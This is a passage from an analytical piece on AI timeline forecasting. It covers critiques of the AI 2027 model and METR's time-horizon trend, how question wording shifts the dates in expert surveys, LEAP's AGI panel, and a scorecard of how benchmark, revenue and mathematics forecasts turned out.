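Critics of the original *AI 2027* model objected most to its assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its current length. An agent with a three-hour horizon would reach a working year in 25 months, and one with a three-second horizon in 36. If every doubling took four months, they would need 38 and 85 months. Under the assumption of shrinking doubling times, the forecast therefore barely depends on the current horizon, which is the one quantity METR measures.

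The modellers first replied that the critics' own chart showed a wide range of medians, from 2027 to 2035. They later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very short. It is still reasonable to argue that doublings will get faster, because going from one-year projects to two-year projects may require fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would also have no finite horizon, so the trend would have to become steeper than an exponential before reaching that point. Nobody knows when that would start, and different assumptions about it can move the forecast by years.

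Other critics question whether METR's tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained and marked by software, so they leave out most of the judgement and coordination in a job. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate.

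They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A 167-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the code between 9 and 33 hours. Kwa and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would only delay the dates. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at seven months per doubling.

This reply fails if AI improves more slowly at real work than on the benchmark. Naam argues that it does in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long. A constant gap of that size would set forecasts back by five or six doublings, but Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between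 June and October. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. His criticism applies less to the November update, which relies mostly on measures of research speed, although the staff surveys among them have their own biases.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agrees with the direction of the November change but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility. He also thinks much of what METR found was already visible in the companies' own statements, so forecasters who made large changes in November should have made many of them earlier.

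Sarma and colleagues call for independent teams to test the assumptions of influential models like these and compare their predictions with outcomes, as climate modellers do. The AI Futures Project publishes its model online with adjustable settings, so outsiders can already see how much each assumption matters, but they can't test Anthropic's redacted data this way.

### How this practice differs from the others

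- The target is a change inside one AI company. Metaculus asks about a system that somebody has announced publicly, and budget offices forecast the national economy.
- The forecasters want people to act on the result. Lifland and colleagues use theirs to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies took that advice, the condition of no deliberate slowdown would fail, and nobody could score the forecast.
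- The date comes from a model of cause and effect, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it. AI Impacts averages researchers' answers without any such model, and Acemoglu's formula takes AI's abilities as given.
- The AI Futures Project aims to revise its forecasts every quarter, while AI Impacts has waited between one and six years between surveys. Frequent revision lets the project react to new evidence within days, but Lifland's median moved by about three years in less than three months, so a plan built around the August forecast would have been out of date by November.

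## How much of the disagreement comes from the question asked

The AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed give a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2098. Sarma and colleagues think differing definitions explain much, but not all, of this kind of disagreement. Listing each group's latest date beside the event it refers to is one way to check.

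| Who answered | When | Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | HLMI: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | FAOL: for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |
| Experts from several fields (LEAP) | April to May 2026 | AGI: most of the panel agrees that a commercial AI system outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | late 2050s |
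| Volunteer forecasters (Metaculus) | March 2026 | One publicly announced system passes four tests, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
| AI Futures Project team | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI progress |

LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, and its date has to be calculated, as explained below. The dates span 71 years, and the dates from two questions in a single survey are 56 years apart.

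### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others questions about the full automation of labor (FAOL). The two groups should therefore have held similar views, so the gap between their forecast dates must come mostly from the questions.

The gap is odd because FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so if machines could do everything an accountant does, from reading invoices to calming a worried client, better and more cheaply than the accountant, they could do the accountant's job. The FAOL definition is also looser in one respect, because it requires only that somebody could build such machines.

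Sarma and colleagues say the date is later because FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. The definition doesn't require deployment, but respondents may have read it that way. The word "occupation" may make people think of employers, regulators and customers who prefer a person, while "task" suggests a test that a machine passes or fails. If so, the 2098 date is partly a forecast of deployment, although AI Impacts meant to ask about capability.

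*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points to two other differences between the questions. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. It also asked the FAOL group about particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, before asking about all of them. Someone who has just tried to imagine a robot surgeon might well give a later date for automating every job. It's hard to believe these differences explain a gap of half a century, and Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why it is so large.

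In the raw 2023 answers, which Adamczewski lists, the median year for full automation of labor (FAOL) was 50 years later than the median year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The rule for combining answers can move a survey's date by decades, but it isn't the main cause of this gap.

The gap shrank from about 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024. In little more than two years, the FAOL date moved 66 years earlier, from 2164 to 2098, which suggests that respondents never had a firm view of it.

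The headline date for FAOL also doesn't represent what a typical researcher believes. In the 2023 data, Adamczewski found that the probabilities respondents gave for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average probability reaches 50% around the year when the two clusters are equally large, so the headline date can be near 2100 even if hardly anyone would name that date. HLMI answers didn't split this way.

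Adamczewski also found that HLMI dates have been reported far more widely than FAOL dates, although AI Impacts gives both equal prominence. Most people who have heard when AI researchers expect machines to match humans have therefore heard only the HLMI date, which is earlier than the FAOL date and conflicts with it.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Half of AI Impacts' respondents supply years and the other half supply probabilities. Someone with consistent beliefs would imply the same date either way, but the median answers in 2023 did not:

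| Event | Asked for a year: time until a 50% chance | Asked for a probability: chance within 20 years | Asked for a probability: longest period offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

The median date for HLMI was 2043 among people who gave a year and 2063 among people who gave a probability. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such wording effects are usually 10 to 15 years.

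The same thing happened with a much more concrete question, about when AI could do the job of a retail salesperson. Half of the people who gave probabilities thought this was at most 50% likely by 2043. Only about 15% of those who gave years thought it would take until 2043 or later to become 50% likely. These are two ways of expressing the same belief, so the shares should have been about equal.

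Nobody has established why respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave earlier dates when asked to name a year than when asked for probabilities by three given dates. People naming a year may start from a familiar round number, such as 20 years, while people given three dates may treat them as near, middling and far, and spread the probabilities to match. AI Impacts combines both kinds of answer, so its headline date lies somewhere between them. The LEAP panel named years for its AGI forecast, the form that gave earlier dates in the survey.

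Wording also affects the probabilities people give for disaster. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how they were asked. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. The second figure is 750,000 times lower.

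But people also disagree widely when they answer the same question. Among researchers surveyed in 2023 who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ran from 2030 to 2073. They all had the same definition. Some may have understood it differently, but a 43-year spread is hard to explain without real disagreement about AI.

### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

Terms are harder to define precisely when a question describes the state of the whole world. LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025, gave panellists three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, using much the same test of cost and reliability as the survey by Karger and colleagues.

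In the slow scenario, AI can do about half the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, and robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer treatments by itself. The moderate scenario lies between them.

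The panellists predicted how the panel would vote in 2030 on which scenario best matched reality, which lets the institute score their forecasts. On average they expected 28% of the votes to go to slow progress, 49% to moderate and 23% to rapid.

One objection on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025 was that the slow scenario, the slowest the institute offered, already described something close to AGI. Panellists who expected AI to stall still had to choose it. A member of the research team replied that "best matching" covered slower outcomes too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Adding more scenarios would also have made the survey longer and the answers less careful.

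The slow scenario now looks modest on software. METR's 50% time horizon had already reached about 12 hours by February 2026, although its tasks are tidier than freelance work. The scenario looks less modest on robots, since in late 2025 Metaculus forecasters didn't expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

The institute also had to correct its first report, which had treated these predicted vote shares as probabilities. It at first agreed only to add the words "best matching", then changed the rest by early December 2025.

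The expected vote of 23% limits the probability of a majority only loosely. If the chance that more than half the panel chooses rapid progress were above 46%, those cases alone would push the expected vote above 0.46 × 50%, or 23%. The answers are therefore compatible with any chance of a majority from 0% to 46%. At 0%, everybody could be certain that about a quarter of the panel will choose rapid progress. At 46%, the panel would give almost even odds to about half of it choosing rapid progress and to nobody choosing it.

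### LEAP's date for AGI

The institute avoided the problem when it asked about AGI in spring 2026. It still relied on the panel's opinion, but it first asked for the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it did.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In a footnote to the same results, the institute instead describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the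 best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, so the footnote could justify a later date than the main definition.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though news reports could easily turn them into "experts expect AGI by 2050". On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which become 20% and 60% when multiplied by 0.8.

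The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them gives 2057 or 2058. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by that year is about 40%.

This is only an approximation, because the median answer to each question may come from different people. Suppose one panellist gives AGI a 95% chance with a median date of 2070, another gives 80% and 2035, and a third gives 55% and 2050. The medians are again 80% and 2050. But the first panellist reaches an overall 50% just after 2070, the second around 2040, and the third only at the date by which they are 91% sure AGI would have arrived if it ever will, which might be 2080. The true median for the group would then be about 2071, not 2057. The institute could settle this by calculating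 the date when each panellist reaches an overall 50%, then taking the median of those dates.

The panel could also agree long after a system first meets the definition. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported, about a fifth of researchers thought AGI already existed, and most of the others disagreed. LEAP's surveys are due to end in 2028, so somebody would have to reassemble a panel for any later vote.

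LEAP's date for AGI is about 15 years later than the AI researchers' date for HLMI. If definitions explained most of the differences between groups, LEAP's date should be earlier. Its AGI doesn't have to do physical work, may cost five times as much as a person and may fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each job, while HLMI must do everything more cheaply than people. LEAP's event is harder in other ways, since the system has to be on sale, beat strong professionals and convince a majority of the panel, but leaving out physical work ought to matter a great deal. The timing of the surveys is another reason to expect an earlier date from LEAP, because its panel answered more than a year after the AI researchers, when most forecasters were bringing their dates forward.

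The panel's mix of professions probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The institute compared the forecasts of its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts in its first three surveys, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, where chance would produce about 20. With around 70 people in most of the groups, the tests could miss modest differences, but probably not a consistent gap of decades. The wording of the question could explain the disagreement on its own, since switching between asking for a year and asking for a probability moved the HLMI date by 20 years in 2023.

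### The gap that remains

The AI Futures Project's definition is the closest match to LEAP's, as both describe AI that could do nearly all non-physical work. In November 2026 its team gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. LEAP's median expert gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039. The two groups' median dates are about 30 years apart.

Some of those 30 years come from the groups' different assumptions. LEAP's experts had to allow for regulation, war and a slow public release, while the AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update (2026)* explains that, until recently, the project's supplementary materials implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. LEAP's survey also closed six months earlier,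 before the evidence from Anthropic that led the project to bring its dates forward.

One comparison avoids nearly all of these differences, because in April 2026 both groups were forecasting the same measure, METR's time horizon at 80% success. LEAP's median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo expected an automated coder by mid-2028, and he thought it would need a horizon of roughly 2,000 hours. He therefore expected a horizon some 250 times as long, about two years sooner. Changing the definitions would not remove this disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

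Asking every group the same question in the same week could show how much of the 30-year gap comes from differences in the questions. The groups would also need to use the same definition, and LEAP's would work if the institute dropped the footnote and the panel vote. Half of each group would give a year and the other half a probability. Everyone would forecast twice, once assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI progress and once without that assumption, and would give separate dates for the system's first use inside a company and for its public release.

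The most useful date to ask about is the end of 2028. The AI Futures team would presumably put the chance of such a system by then at about half or higher. LEAP's median expert put it at 20% by 2039, so their figure for 2028 would have to be lower. Independent judges could then blindly compare work by AI and by professionals in a random sample of non-physical occupations. One result wouldn't prove either group's method right, but it would come within about two years, while most of the dates in the table are at least a decade away.

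## How the forecasts have turned out so far

Most AGI forecasts can't be scored for years, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI have reached their deadlines, and AI has reached the milestones predicted in others ahead of schedule. These cover benchmark scores, mathematics, company revenue and the use of AI at work.

### Predictions made before 2022

The oldest predictions of human-level AI were too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. For a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates looked much like those of amateurs. Among respondents who named a year in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine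 intelligence (HLMI) was also 20 years ahead. That forecast may still be right, but the 20-year figure seems to come partly from habit.

Forecasts of test scores have more often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted scores on several benchmarks. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected the best system to score about 13% by mid-2022, but it scored about 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that over the whole experiment, which ran to 2023, Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Steinhardt had the advantage of working in the field, and he also scored the contest he took part in.

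A Metaculus tournament on AI progress that offered cash prizes had a similar result. According to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, which covered the 69 of 111 questions that had resolved, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on the other measures.

AI Impacts' first survey did better. In 2016, its 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school essay. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers and found no general tendency to predict milestones too early or too late. But a commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the 2022 survey suggested this was luck. Researchers that year put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months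 and at least one that AI had already reached.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a more direct comparison because superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions at the same time. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts on them that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

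The resolved AI questions included three benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. MMLU tests knowledge of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
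|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI doing this at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%, which give Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

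But the two groups had almost the same accuracy over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect optimism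 about their own field, as well as knowledge of it.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

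### Forecasts by the standing expert panel

Several early forecasts by LEAP, the institute's standing panel, also turned out too low, one of them within weeks.

Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, meeting the 2030 forecast about five years early.

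A reader pointed out that this score came from only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, each of the top four models had solved one of them, and the four together had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would still get five or more of 15 right about one time in six. However, Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which is too high to explain by luck.

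Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and in October 2026 published a comparison of forecasts with outcomes. He had forecast that the best AI score on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panellists expected lower scores, but AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

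| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% or more by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd), lower for most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | about 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
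| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time horizon forecast looks more accurate than the others, partly because METR has added no models since May. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that METR measured Anthropic's Mythos preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so a forecast for December had nearly come true in May. Unless METR adds a model this month, the official answer will stay at 3.1 hours, a little below the experts' forecast.

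The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours, up from a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, implies about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one about every seven months. METR estimated the same rate for the whole period since 2019. For models released since 2023, METR estimated that 50% horizons doubled every 131 days, which would have given 5.8 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of 6 hours.

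The forecast of AI use at work was only slightly too low. If AI assisted with 5.7% of work at the end of 2025, its use would have to grow about 26% a year to reach the panel's median forecast of 18% in 2030, and 45% a year to reach Todd's own forecast of 12% by 2027. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds they were right.

### The mathematics forecasts

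In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers predicted that AI would solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Todd reports that by October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

The survey's date was therefore 28 years late. How serious this error was depends on how likely researchers thought the early years were. For HLMI, the median respondent in 2023 put the 10% date a quarter of the way from 2023 to the 50% date. If their beliefs about the mathematics problem followed a similar pattern, they gave it a 10% chance of being solved by about 2032 and only a few per cent by September 2026.

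LEAP's experts did better. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* puts their probability for 2030 at 20%. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave only a 7% chance by December 2027.

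Panellists with low forecasts often relied on a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began, which suggests a 3% to 4% chance each year that somebody would solve one of the other six. That is a reasonable estimate for human mathematicians, but it doesn't account for how quickly AI was improving. Others saw that AI could apply known techniques but doubted that it could do original mathematics. Todd made a version of this mistake, thinking there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding new ideas.

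Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus dismissed his July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

### A year of forecasts by people who follow AI closely

In a survey that opened in December 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026), written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, compares their median forecasts with the results.

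| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in open-source software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
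| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was still open, raising the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to about 72%, so some respondents had much less progress left to predict. The median forecasts were good, with scores far above the forecast only on Cybench and below it only on SWE-bench Verified.

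AI Digest's readers correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of about 40% for the end of 2025. Most of the experts and superforecasters whom LEAP surveyed about eight months later, in August 2025, expected less than 32% a year after that. The two surveys may have counted scores differently, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Respondents did less well on risk, where they forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those three forecasts is 0.26, no better than saying 50% each time.

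Epoch AI found that many respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts much help making such weapons. Others overestimated how reluctant a company would be to report dangerous abilities. The same assumption made respondents' Cybench forecasts too low.

The largest error was in the revenue forecast. Part of it came from the survey itself, which gave a starting point of $4.7 billion based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold from the survey's figure. The same growth from the true total would have given almost $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about half of the error in proportional terms. The other half came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew about 4.8-fold over the year.

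Ajeya Cotra came third in this contest. She reports on Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Most other forecasters were too pessimistic about benchmarks, so her error is a reason to doubt that everyone who follows AI closely underestimates it.

### The pace of events in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario is unusual because it makes many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo score it by comparing how long real progress took to reach a given point with how long it took in the scenario. At 65% of the scenario's pace, ten months of real progress cover what the scenario covers in six and a half months.

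That estimate, from February 2026, depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the measures. When they averaged the results for each category, they got 58% to 66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power. They preferred the first method because they think computing power is a less direct sign of what AI can do.

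The results also varied a great deal between measures:

- Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slow. The story had AI reaching 85% by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind the story. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the project had published, which contained an error.
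- The estimated speed-up of AI research fell behind, mostly because the project lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

The scenario also described a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead has been roughly zero to two months.

A member of the team explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the 80% mark for "frontier lab revenue" averaged revenue, which was ahead of the story, and valuation, which was behind it. The two errors partly cancel out, so the average hides both.

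By August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year in September, compared with $38 billion for the largest AI company in the story. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up its own development by as much as it does five months later in the story. Their conclusion rests on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

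Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its authors described its scenario as the single most likely path, but their median dates were later, so progress somewhat slower than in the scenario is close to what they expected.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a similar essay from the previous year, has a more mixed record. In it, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and the other four as open or too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that models anyone can download would become less important.

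### Company leaders and industry analysts

Todd finds that AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. By his rule, what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. Many of their statements are too vague to support such a precise rule, but it fits the common pattern of predicted events happening late.

Some of the best-known forecasts have failed. AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that uses AI models to check its verdicts, had settled five of the eleven forecasts it tracks by September 2026 and counted only one as correct. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The correct forecast was that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal, on which the safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against Paul Christiano.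 The bet shows that Yudkowsky thought the medal more likely than Christiano did, but he may still have put the chance well below 50%.

The site logs the boldest predictions it can find, which fail more often than cautious ones, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often company leaders are right. Some verdicts also depend on the choice of measure. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. The site marks this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This growth shows that his advice was bad, but not whether AI read scans better than radiologists by 2021.

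State of AI Report (2026), whose predictions cover less famous events, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded predictions. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were full hits, the lowest share of any year, and five more were partly right.

Its authors find that most of their misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion to train a single model within a year, but that took longer. Counting partly correct predictions as half, they scored 75% on what AI companies would do and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. But they had graded only four predictions on each of the last two subjects, so one more hit on either would have raised its score to 63%.

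A success rate of 48% would show great skill if each prediction had a 10% chance of coming true on the evidence available at the time, but no skill if each had a 60% chance. The forecasters argue that most of their predictions were about unlikely events, but they don't publish a probability with each one, so nobody can check this.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

Todd's first explanation is that forecasters averaged an old trend with a new one. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether that would last. His own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued.

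Suppose an agent can complete a one-hour task. After 20 months, it could complete a 7-hour task if its time horizon doubles every seven months, or a 32-hour task if it doubles every four. A forecaster who assumes the midpoint, 5.5 months, expects 12 hours. If the two trends are equally likely, 12 hours is a defensible middle forecast, but the result will probably be close to 7 or 32. Kokotajlo also used 5.5 months in December 2025 before he cut it to 4, so people with short timelines made much the same error.

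A wide range is the better response to this kind of doubt, but forecasters tend not to give one. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a survey that asked his readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about how an AI system would rank in a programming contest, so many gave narrow ranges in different places that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of the readers' ranges. At least half of the readers therefore had to be wrong, when only a tenth should be.

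The second explanation is that people expect test scores to rise by a fixed number of percentage points, even when the scores are doubling. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years. Someone who sees it rise from 2% to 4% in the first six months and expects two more points every six months would predict only 10%.

Scores can't keep doubling once they pass 50%, so odds are a better measure of progress. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% (odds of about 1 to 49) to 40% (2 to 3) during 2025, and to 94% (almost 16 to 1) in the first nine months of 2026. In percentage points, progress seemed to speed up sharply, from 38 points in a year to 54 in nine months. The odds rose about 33-fold in the first period and 23-fold in the second, so their monthly growth rate increased by only about a fifth. Extending the 2025 growth rate in the odds would have predicted a score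 of about 96% for the end of 2026.

Forecasters have to choose a scale and a stretch of past data before they know which trend will continue. On SWE-bench Verified, the odds of success rose only from about 2.5 to 4.2 between o3's announcement and the end of 2025, so people who expected scores to approach 100% quickly were wrong.

Cotra's biological anchors model badly underestimated progress in algorithms. Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's article, attributes the error to her data. Her estimate came mainly from one paper on how much computing power it took to match AlexNet, an image recognition system from 2012. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the easy savings on that task, while there was much more left to gain at the frontier.

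### What the record can and can't prove

Any comparison made before a deadline favours people who expected fast progress. If a panel forecasts a score of 33% by 2030, a higher score in 2025 shows that the forecast was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until 2030. Todd made his comparison in October 2026, and several of the forecasts he marked as beaten were for the end of that year. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss. AI Digest avoided this problem by scoring every question in its survey after the deadline, and the median forecasts were too high on some questions and too low on others.

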